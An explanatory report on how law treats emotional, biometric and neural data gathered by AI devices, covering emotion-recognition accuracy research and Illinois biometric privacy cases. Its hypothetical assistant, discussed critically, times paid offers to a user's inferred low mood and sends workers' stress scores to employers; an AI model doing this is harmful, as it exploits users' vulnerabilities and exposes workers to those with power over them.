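# Governing emotional, biometric and neural data collected by AI systems

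## What the data are and how AI systems use them

Affective, biometric and neural data are personal data that come from a person's body or behaviour. Affective data are any data used to infer a person's emotions or mood, including facial expression, voice, heart rate and written text. Biometric data are produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural features, as when software measures a face so that a camera can recognise it later. Some laws treat such data as biometric only if they can identify the person. Neural data come from measuring the activity of the nervous system, and laws differ on whether they include data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. AI systems can draw conclusions from all of these data, for example that a person is anxious, based on a voice recording. These conclusions are called inferred data.

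Legislators have mostly dealt with emotional, biometric and neural data separately. Illinois has a biometric privacy act, Chile's constitution protects brain activity, and the European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition. Victory's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* counts four US states that had passed neural data laws by mid-2025. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to cover what these laws leave out. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, protects information from medical settings and so typically doesn't cover data collected by consumer devices, according to *When Thought Becomes Data*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

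### Three devices, and where the categories overlap

Emteq Labs' Sense glasses collect affective data about their wearer. Sensors in the frame track how facial skin moves as the muscles beneath it work. Archer, Mavridou and colleagues report in *OCOsense™ Smart Glasses for Analyzing Facial Expressions Using Optomyographic Sensors* that the sensors do this accurately without touching the skin. When Emteq announced the product, TechSpot listed mood among its readings. The data go to a phone app and a cloud platform. The camera in ordinary smart glasses could not record these facial movements because it faces away from the wearer.

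Some doorbell cameras collect biometric data. Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, has a feature called Familiar Faces that recognises regular visitors. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that, to do this, the camera must take a faceprint, a numerical description of a face, from everyone who comes into view. That includes couriers who have never heard of the feature. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) or Quebec, "due to specific legislation".

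Neurable supplies technology for headphones that collect neural data by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Its privacy policy covers raw EEG, which the company collects only from users who opt in, and the focus levels it derives from EEG. Neurable says it may also infer other health data from the data it holds.

A single signal can belong to several categories at once, and voice is the clearest case. *VoxGuard* (2025), a framework for measuring speech privacy, notes that speech carries both words and biometric identity. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) lists emotions and state of health among the side information in speech, and price gouging among the resulting threats. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) describes a competition to conceal a speaker's identity while keeping the words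 and emotional tone intact. If that succeeded completely, the recording might no longer count as biometric data under a law whose definition requires identification. It would still reveal the speaker's mood, and a company that received it through a user's account would still know who the speaker was.

The cameras in virtual-reality headsets capture tens or hundreds of images of the eye per second. The iris pattern in these images identifies a person, and the eye's movements can be used to infer emotional state and mental load, as *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality* describes. Brain signals can also identify people. *Representation Learning and Pattern Recognition in Cognitive Biometrics* surveys the research field devoted to this, although Victory observes that companies do not currently use neural data to identify people.

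There is no sharp line between neural data and ordinary bodily signals. Nerves control the heart, lungs and hands, so a very broad definition of neural data would cover data from smartwatches and typing. Victory argues that heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, when combined to infer an emotion, are functionally no different from data taken directly from the nervous system, and may reveal more. CSIS argues instead that heart rate or a face scan allows only indirect guesses about emotion, whereas neural data can show what people think and when they intend to act. Victory seems closer to the truth for consumer products, because a focus level from a pair of headphones is also an indirect guess.

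### From sensor to action

An AI system goes from measuring a body to acting on the result in six steps: sensor, signal, extracted features, inference, stored profile and action. A research wristband from Meta shows the early steps in unusual detail. Kaifosh and Reardon built it to let people control a computer with small hand movements (*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, 2025).

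The sensor is a wristband with 48 electrode pins that samples the electrical activity of muscles, known as electromyography (EMG), 2,000 times a second. According to Kaifosh and Reardon, this activity provides information about the commands that the central nervous system sends to the muscles. Raw voltages mean little by themselves, so software condenses them into features. For handwriting, the features summarise the power of the signal at different frequencies. A neural network then infers, for instance, that the wearer has just written a particular letter with an imaginary pen. Test users wrote about 21 words a minute this way.

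The network worked for people whose signals were not in its training data, because the team had trained it on recordings from many volunteers (up to 6,627, depending on the task). A company with such a model can draw conclusions about a new user within minutes, without first building a history of that person.

What happens after the inference depends on the product. Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers the wristbands that control its AI glasses, describes software on the band that turns a finger pinch into a command, such as one to play music. Wrist signals go to Meta's servers when, for example, a user files a bug report. Meta then keeps them until the user deletes them or closes the account.

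A command to play music is over in a second, whereas a record of moods gains value as it grows. Meta described a system of that kind in a patent application published in July 2026. It has announced no such product, and companies often file for ideas that they never build. Still, the application follows the chain to its end, as The Hacker News (2026) reported:

- **Sensor and signal.** Smart glasses, a phone, a watch, headphones or a home speaker record the user's speech, in some versions all day.
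- **Features.** The system transcribes the words and also registers tone, pace, sighs and laughs. It can add pupil size, blink rate, screen time and the posts that the user views or likes.
- **Inference.** In the wording of the application, which 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* quoted, an "emotional-state machine learning model" interprets these cues. Each stretch of audio receives an emotional label, with a pointer to the words behind it.
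- **Stored profile.** The system logs every label with the time, the place and what the user was doing, and summarises the pattern over a day or a month. One sample summary reads: "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends."
- **Action.** A workout coach eases off when the user seems discouraged, and may "admonish" a user who seems to be slacking.

A wrong label enters the profile as easily as a correct one, and the coach still acts on it. Current products may well miss much of what a voice conveys. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) found that real-time voice systems often behave as if speech were only a transcript.

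### Where a law can intervene

A law can regulate the collection of data, the inferences drawn from it, the use of those inferences, or the sale of the data. Illinois's biometric act mainly regulates collection, so a doorbell that scans every passing face is a legal risk there. Sale is the most familiar worry with neural data. According to Popular Science's *When technology can read your brain waves, who owns your thoughts?*, the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, examined 30 neurotechnology companies and found that two thirds explicitly mentioned sharing consumers' data with third parties and only 16 let consumers withdraw consent under certain conditions.

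A rule about one step in handling data may not cover the others. Amazon's Halo wearable, launched in 2020 and discontinued in 2023, had a feature that inferred mood from the pitch and pace of the user's voice. It processed voice samples on the user's phone and then deleted them, which left no recordings in the cloud to sell or leak, but it still inferred the user's mood. Senator Amy Klobuchar pressed federal health regulators about the device, calling its data collection unusually intrusive.

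The law is harder to apply to inferences than to recordings. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), inferences about a person are personal data, including those an AI agent keeps in its memory (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The person can ask to see and correct them, but this works only if somebody can find them. A label with a timestamp is easy to find, but a language model can adjust its next reply to a gloomy message without separately recording that the person is sad, and then there is no record to hand over.

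Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, explains why it matters which step a law regulates. Suppose an employer receives a score that classes a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score may come from neural signals recorded by a wearable device, or from the applicant's writing and old posts online. A law on neural data would cover only the score from the wearable, even though the score and the decision are the same in both cases, so an employer could avoid the law by switching to text. Horiuchi would therefore attach duties to the inputs and how a system elicits them, to the resulting claim about a person's mind, and to what an institution does with that claim. These duties would also cover an inference used to adapt a conversation on the spot, even if no record remained.

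Horiuchi also distinguishes two kinds of harm. An institution may rely on a wrong inference, or it may use a correct one to expose a secret or exploit a weakness. More accurate systems make the first harm less likely and the second more likely, so a rule that requires only accuracy would be a poor safeguard against manipulation.

There is a case for rules based on the source of the data. Horiuchi concedes that they are easier to administer, because an official can check whether a device measures nerves more easily than what a score means, and that some neural devices are invasive or hard to refuse. A catch-all category of "mental data" would include ordinary communication and give guesses the status of facts. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions whether AI can infer health or sexual orientation from nearly any data. That ability would seriously undermine the legal distinction between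 sensitive and ordinary data, but much of the belief in it rests on grandiose claims from parts of the AI community. CSIS reports that large technology companies tend to prefer rules based on the risk of a use over restrictions on whole types of data.

### The legal tools

In the United States, the usual approach is to classify a type of data as sensitive, which subjects it to stricter rules. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) shows that the strictness of these rules varies by state. Colorado requires companies to get a consumer's opt-in consent before processing sensitive data and, with some exceptions, sensitive inferences. California lets a business use sensitive data without asking first, but consumers can opt out by limiting that use to certain purposes, chiefly what the service reasonably needs. Some states also require consent before a company sells or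 shares data. Connecticut requires it for the sale of sensitive data, and Montana requires separate consent before a company passes neural data to most third parties.

Consent is a weak protection when people cannot realistically refuse, and some lawmakers have instead banned certain uses of AI in particular settings. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines run up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Outside those settings, the Act has a milder requirement that people be told when a system is inferring their emotions from biometric signals. The Hacker News reported that this requirement would start in August 2026.

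A regulator or an attorney general can enforce these rules by investigating and seeking fines or a court order. A private right of action instead lets individuals sue without waiting for an official. Illinois grants that right under its biometric act, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Ring does not offer its Familiar Faces feature in either state, so private lawsuits cannot be the only deterrent.

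### The example assistant and its two uses

Laws like these are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. The case here is a hypothetical consumer product, the example assistant, that combines text chat, voice, camera glasses, an EMG wristband and long-term memory. Most of its parts have counterparts on the market. Meta's glasses, for instance, pick up speech and background sound after a wake word such as "Hey Meta", or when the wearer accidentally activates the voice service. Software alone can turn camera glasses into a biometric device. In June 2026, Meta removed unreleased face-recognition code from the app that accompanies its glasses after a public outcry (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*). The invented part is that the assistant also treats tension in the wrist muscles as a sign of stress, whereas Meta's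 notice presents those signals only as a way to control a device.

The assistant has two uses that a law might want to reach.

| Step | The offer at home | The report at work |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and signal | Chat, microphones and wristband supply text, speech and muscle activity in the evening | The same sources supply them during working hours |
| Features | Short replies, slow speech, long pauses | Clipped messages, fast speech, tense muscles |
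| Inference | Low mood | High stress |
| Stored profile | A note in memory that the user is lowest late on Sundays | A weekly stress score under the worker's name |
| Action | The assistant offers a paid subscription at the low point | The assistant sends the score to the employer |

In the example of the offer at home, the data never leave the company that collected them, so a restriction on selling data would not apply, and the user probably accepted the terms of service long ago. Horiuchi treats this kind of system, which changes its persuasive strategy to suit a vulnerability it has inferred, as hypothetical because the studies cited in that paper did not test one from end to end. In the example of the report at work, the score goes to someone with power over the worker's pay and job, and a worker who declines to wear the devices may face negative consequences.

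Both uses are also possible without sensors. The assistant could infer low mood or stress from typed messages alone and make the same offer or send the same report. It would then hold affective data, but no faceprint, voiceprint or recording of nerve or muscle activity.

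## How accurately AI infers emotions and mental states

Suppose the example assistant has noted that its user is lowest late on Sundays. A researcher needs something to check that note against, and feelings are harder to verify than whether a camera has matched a face to the right name. For emotions, researchers mostly use either the person's own report or the judgement of observers who saw the same face or read the same message. Self-reports have flaws, since people forget what they felt or lack a word for it. But most large datasets contain only observers' labels, so a system can score well by matching those labels and still be wrong about what the person felt.

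### Faces

Many people assume that a scowl shows anger and a smile shows happiness, and companies have built products on that assumption. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) checked it against research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A facial expression is good evidence of an emotion only if people usually make it when they feel that emotion and seldom make it otherwise.

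The review drew on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected facial expression in only 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. How often people make the same expression without the emotion was largely unknown, because most studies did not report it. One individual finding was that only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people.

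Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they concluded that the link is too weak to justify inferring a particular person's emotion from their expression. A later study by Barrett's group found that even actors portray the same emotion with a variety of facial expressions, according to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*.

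Software has to detect a facial movement, such as a lowered brow, before interpreting it. The review reports that programs matched trained human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces, but less than 83% in a 2017 contest with everyday images. Better cameras and models can close that gap, but they don't make a lowered brow better evidence of anger. Barrett and co-authors made this point about software that tracks job applicants' faces during interviews, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019).

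Other researchers think that faces reveal more than the review concluded. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner replied that testing six basic emotions does not test facial expression in general. They argued that expressions vary far beyond those six, and that researchers will need large datasets and machine learning to show how much they reveal.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, built a dataset of facial expressions paired with reported feelings. Cowen works at Hume AI, which sells a facial-expression model. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, recorded their faces by webcam as they watched short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. They then chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. The team used 45,231 of these recordings to try to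 predict the average feeling that each video aroused. Its predictions correlated with the reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan when it averaged the expressions of many viewers. The correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan when it used a single viewer's recording.

The two camps thus differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions. A film studio could learn which scene frightens people from the faces of a test audience, but an employer assessing one job applicant has only a single recording. That recording is probably also less revealing than those in the study, because viewers in the study were told to use their faces expressively. Culture adds another source of error, since many expressions were much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe for similar feelings. A system calibrated on Americans would therefore tend to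 underrate what Japanese users feel.

*Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) recounts a further objection, that a statistical method in Cowen's earlier work may favour the emotion categories the researchers chose beforehand. This dispute over how many distinct emotions there are matters less for regulation than the weak result for individuals, which both sides report.

General-purpose AI models can label emotions in faces without special training. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 11,072 face images to 20 models that handle both pictures and text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.55%, compared with about 13% for guessing. GPT-5 scored only 23%, largely because it tended to label blurry faces neutral. Most models scored above 80% on happiness, and nearly all failed on contempt.

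Such scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits on which models had seemed to do little better than chance. One of its prompts demanded exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three still had to list 22 more. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven fairly small models one yes/no question per emotion and measured how much probability each model gave to "yes". They focused on the five emotions on which experts agree most. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with an individual expert on these emotions averaged 0.553, compared with 0.468 between two experts.

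By that measure, AI already judges these expressions at least as well as a psychologist. But the people in the portraits do not exist, so the ratings measure only how an expression looks to others, not what anyone feels. On the benchmark's other 35 emotions, even the experts' agreement with each other was 0.163.

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested an AI model's descriptions of the emotions of people working alongside a robot. The descriptions were very similar to observers' labels in one study (0.860) and less similar to participants' own reports in another (0.693). Memory may explain part of the difference, because participants reported their feelings only after the robot had handed over an object. But as the title suggests, people can also look angry when they are concentrating.

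The example assistant's outward-facing camera doesn't record its user's face, but it records what the user is looking at, which can also be informative. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well models could predict viewers' emotions from a picture alone. For the average viewer, the best model reached 84% to 89% of the level of agreement among humans, though it did worse at predicting how stirred up people would feel. In a small pilot, adding background facts about the individual viewer did not consistently improve the predictions. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) added measurements of where viewers looked. The emotion viewers saw in an actor was easier to predict than the emotion they felt themselves.

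### Voice and text

Hearing a person's voice can help AI models recognise emotions when the face is hard to see. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven recent models on recordings with impaired signals. When facial detail was poor, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 49.82 out of 100 with sound and 37.31 without it on F1, a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. The best overall score was still only 46.61, though several of the models were the small, cheap versions in their families, and larger ones may do better. In an earlier test, *MME-Emotion* (2025), none of the 20 models reached 40% on recognising emotions.

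*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well strangers and language models could identify writers' emotions from text. In the study, 123 people in the United States labelled 729 of their own social media posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Strangers and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. Measured against the writers' own labels, the models' F1 score was 0.40 out of 1. Strangers scored 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of these. Newer models may well score higher, but the low human scores suggest that writers leave much of what they feel out of their posts.

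*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that with speech, too, observers consistently agree with one another more than with the speaker about what the speaker feels. One likely reason is that observers share ideas about how anger or joy sounds, and apply them to people who may be hiding a feeling or faking one. Some feelings are easier to miss than others. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants often reported admiration, fear or relief that annotators had not noticed. A customer who is afraid of losing money can still write a polite message. A model trained on observers' labels also learns their errors, and more labels of the same kind will not correct them.

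Models do much better on questions about emotions in general. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses the emotion Alfonso most likely feels. The tests describe fictional situations, and experts or psychological theory determine the correct answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell what a real user feels.

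The result still matters for steering users, because three of the five tests cover how to manage one's own or someone else's emotions. The example assistant may be better at choosing how to handle a user's low mood than at detecting it.

The assistant also has the advantage of remembering months of conversation, whereas these tests gave the models a single post, picture or story. Li and colleagues found that telling the models a writer's demographic traits helped only marginally. But a user who once typed "Sunday evenings are always awful" has stated the feeling directly, and the assistant can store it without any skill at reading emotions.

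### Implants, scanners and consumer devices

Measuring the nervous system directly does not establish what someone feels. Barrett and colleagues found no measure of body or brain that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the electrical conductance of the skin can rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies report brain patterns for particular emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues later predicted dozens of emotions from brain scans of people watching 2,185 evocative videos. Brain activity clearly carries information about emotion in the laboratory, but researchers are still some way from a general test for an emotion such as anger.

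Words are an easier target, because a researcher can ask someone to think a given sentence and then check the output. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes four people who had lost clear speech through illness or stroke and had electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences while a computer decoded the signals in real time. The computer got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two participants tried.

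The team also looked for thoughts that nobody had asked the participants to put into words. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up numbers that tended to rise. When the researchers asked for freer thoughts, such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, and the decoder could not produce complete, intelligible sentences.

Most speech implants decode a person's attempts to speak aloud, but Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on such attempts also picked up inner speech at better than chance, which creates a privacy problem. They tested two safeguards. One trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. The other keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system identified whether the keyword had occurred with 98.75% accuracy.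 Users depend on the manufacturer to include these safeguards.

*Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions, but Kunz and colleagues later decoded imagined speech from those regions. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* (2024), a decoder with only eight possible words was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other, where chance was 12.5%.

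Brain scanners don't require surgery, but they are large and slow. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin reported a language decoder based on functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Three volunteers each spent about 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories. The decoder could then produce the gist of new stories they heard or imagined, though often in different words. A decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance, and volunteers could disrupt decoding by silently naming animals. The method needed a cooperative subject and a large scanner, so in that form it posed little risk of being used to read people's minds secretly.

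Consumer EEG devices are the easiest to wear but record brain activity in the least detail. Their electrodes sit outside the skull, where each picks up the combined activity of a great many nerve cells, along with interference from jaw and forehead muscles. This signal can support broad estimates, such as whether the wearer is drowsy. Neurable's focus level is a similarly broad estimate. Kunz and colleagues used electrodes inside the brain, so their results do not show what headphones can do.

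EMG wristbands are accurate at the narrower task of recognizing hand movements. In *Recognition of Handwriting from Electromyography* (2009), Linderman, Lebedev and Erlichman reconstructed handwriting from muscle signals in the hand and forearm. *Advances in electromyography armbands for gesture recognition and multimodal fusion* (2025) describes devices that distinguish five gestures with 94% to 96% accuracy. In all these cases, as with Meta's research wristband, the wearer makes the gesture deliberately and can see whether the device recognized it correctly.

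That record does not support the example assistant's use of wrist tension as a sign of stress. The wrist may also be tense because the wearer is carrying shopping. The signal may still identify the wearer, since *Intelligent Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) lists biometric identification among the uses of EMG.

### A stress detector and 1,000 workers

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 100 of an employer's 1,000 workers are severely stressed, and an AI assistant flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the other workers unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 80 workers who are severely stressed and 90 who are not, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. These figures are invented for illustration, and the accuracy rates are probably generous for a system that has to match what people really feel.

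| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely stressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not severely stressed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The assistant flags 170 people, but 90 of them are not severely stressed, so only 47% of its flags are right. Workers who are not severely stressed outnumber those who are by nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the larger group produces more flags than correctly flagging 80% of the smaller one. If only 20 workers were severely stressed, the assistant would flag 16 of them and 98 others, and 14% of its flags would be right.

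A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as 89% accurate, since it classifies 890 of the 1,000 workers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. A more useful figure for an employer or court is the share of flags that are correct in a similar workplace.

Repeated scoring makes the problem worse. If the assistant sends a score every week and its errors are independent, about 310 of the 900 unstressed workers will receive at least one false flag within four weeks. But the errors would probably recur for the same workers. Someone who always writes curt messages might get a false flag every week, and a manager could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

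Inferences that are too unreliable for judging an individual worker can still be good enough for targeting customers. Among all 1,000 people, one in ten is severely stressed, but among those flagged by the same detector, nearly one in two is. A company that wanted to make an offer to severely stressed people could reach them almost five times as efficiently by targeting flagged users as by picking users at random. The detector's mistakes would do the company little harm, because a user who is feeling fine can ignore the offer.

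### Harm from error and harm from accuracy

Of two workers whom the assistant flags, one is calm and loses a promotion because of the false alarm. The other is close to a breakdown and has told nobody, but the employer now knows because of the flag. The first case fits what Horiuchi calls relying on a wrong inference and the second fits exploiting a correct one, and the workers need different rules.

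To protect the calm worker from errors, a law could require the vendor to test the detector against workers' own reports, in workplaces like hers, and to publish how many flags are false. It could also entitle her to see and dispute her score, and forbid her employer to act on the score alone. Where a mistake would be serious enough, lawmakers might reasonably ban a system until it passes such tests. Barrett and colleagues give the example of criminal defendants, who can lose their freedom or even their lives when others misjudge their emotions.

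None of this helps the worker who is close to a breakdown, because her score is correct. She needs a rule that keeps her employer from obtaining or using the score however accurate it is, such as a ban on collecting the data at work or a duty of confidentiality on the company behind the assistant. Similarly, a rule against timing sales offers to moments of inferred distress would protect the user at home whose mood really is lowest on Sundays. That rule should not depend on how often the inferences are right, since targeting can be profitable even when half of them are wrong.

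The EU cited doubts about the science when it restricted emotion recognition. A ban that rested on those doubts alone would become harder to defend as the systems improved.

Rules meant to reduce errors can also increase the harm that accurate inferences cause. An obvious way to improve a stress detector is to collect more data, for example by adding a sensor, keeping a longer history or regularly asking workers how they feel. A worker who uses her right to dispute a score may also have to tell her employer how she really feels.

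## Illinois's biometric privacy act and the laws of Texas and Washington

The duties in Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) begin when a company collects the data, so the law protects people from accurate scans as well as faulty ones. A company that wants to scan a face or take a voiceprint must first explain the collection in writing and get a signed release. If it does not, the person can sue. Texas protects nearly the same data but lets only its attorney general enforce the law. Washington's My Health My Data Act is newer and covers some conclusions about health that a company draws from other data.

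### The clauses of the Illinois act

In 2008, companies were testing finger-scan payments in Illinois grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. According to the findings that open the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), this worried legislators because a person can change a compromised social security number but not a fingerprint. Their concern was identity theft, and the act does not mention emotions.

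The Illinois act covers a closed list of "biometric identifiers": retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The list does not include brain waves, heart rate or muscle signals, and the act expressly excludes photographs and writing samples. The act also covers "biometric information", which is information based on a listed identifier, but only if it is used to identify someone. A mood label derived from a voiceprint would therefore probably not qualify, because it does not identify the speaker.

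A company that holds listed data must publish a schedule for destroying them. The deadline is when the data have served their original purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting anything, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release, which the person can sign electronically. In employment, the act defines the release as one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment", so an employer can make signing a requirement of the job.

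A company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from a person's identifiers, even with that person's consent. It may disclose them with consent, to complete a payment the person requested, or when a law or warrant requires it. It must also protect them at least as carefully as its other confidential data.

The Illinois act exempts several kinds of organisation, including government agencies, their contractors and many financial institutions. In an August ruling, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the exemption to a technology company that had supplied voice identification to a financial planning firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). The act also excludes data from patients in a health care setting. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports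 that the same court revived a suit against an eyewear company over its online "virtual try-on" tool because judges need more evidence on whether the health care exemption applies. The makers of a wellness assistant might well try the same defence.

A person who wins a suit can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if these are higher. The company may also have to pay the person's legal fees.

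### Lawsuits without proof of harm

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation of their rights under the act without showing that it harmed them. A mother had sued after the amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The ruling matters because few people can show how an unauthorised scan has harmed them.

Facebook agreed to a $650 million settlement over Tag Suggestions, a feature that recognised users' friends in photographs, and a federal court gave final approval in February 2021. Its parent company, Meta, paid another $68.5 million to settle claims over Instagram in 2023, according to a complaint that the law firm Loevy & Loevy (2026) filed in a new case against Meta.

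The act has also changed what a company may sell. Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. To settle a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022, it agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Clearview could not afford a large payment to the people in the photographs, so a separate settlement in 2025 gave them a 23% stake in the company. The stake was worth roughly $52 million at the time, but what they eventually receive depends partly on how well the company does.

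In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every fingerprint scan without proper consent was a new violation. White Castle, a fast-food chain, required employees to scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use its computers. It estimated that, with up to 9,500 current and former employees in the case, damages could exceed $17 billion. McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update* recounts that the majority recognised this problem but left it to the legislature. The majority also reasoned that if only the first scan counted, a company that had already broken the law would have "little incentive to course correct".

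### Damages before and after the 2024 amendment

Under an August 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and the person can recover at most once. If each of White Castle's 9,500 workers scanned a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts, that would be 500 scans each and 4.75 million in all, but the workers could now recover at most 9,500 times in total.

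| Maximum damages for one year of scans | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent ($1,000) | $4.75 billion | $9.5 million |
| Reckless or intentional ($5,000) | $23.75 billion | $47.5 million |

Under the old rule, a second year of scanning the same workers would have doubled the damages, but now it adds nothing. However, the amendment limits damages for collection and disclosure separately, and the limit for disclosure applies to each recipient. An employer that also sent the fingerprints to a payroll vendor could owe each worker a second award.

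The largest damages figures were theoretical because judges can award less than the maximum. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits already under way, but the Seventh Circuit decided in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* on 1 April 2026 that it does. *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that Illinois law applies changes in remedies, but not changes in people's duties, to pending cases. The legislature had rewritten the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties unchanged. For one plaintiff with 1,500 scans, the ruling replaced a possible $7.5 million with a single recovery, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

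*Clay* binds federal courts in Illinois, but it is only a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide. Several state courts had ruled the other way, and the state's appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue when the law firm Thompson Coburn wrote *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Plaintiffs with old claims therefore have a reason to stay out of federal court. Experts still expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

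### Whether a scan must be able to identify someone

An emotion detector can measure a face or voice without knowing whose it is. Whether the Illinois act covers such a measurement depends on whether a voiceprint or scan of face geometry counts as an identifier even when it cannot identify anyone.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in California, answered no in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature cropped each face, straightened and scaled the crop, and converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature. The software compared this signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted it a fraction of a second after creating it. Facebook made templates only for its own users, so it had none of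 Zellmer.

On one part of the argument, the Ninth Circuit agreed with Zellmer that the act covers people who have never dealt with Facebook, because it protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer". The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to require Facebook to get consent from strangers.

Zellmer still lost the case. He argued that the act lists face scans and sets no further test. The Ninth Circuit replied that an identifier, in the ordinary meaning of the word, has to identify. It relied partly on a US Supreme Court case about a woman who had spread chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's mistress. The chemicals fitted the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court refused to stretch the term to cover them. Nobody could identify a person from a face signature, so the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not apply to it.

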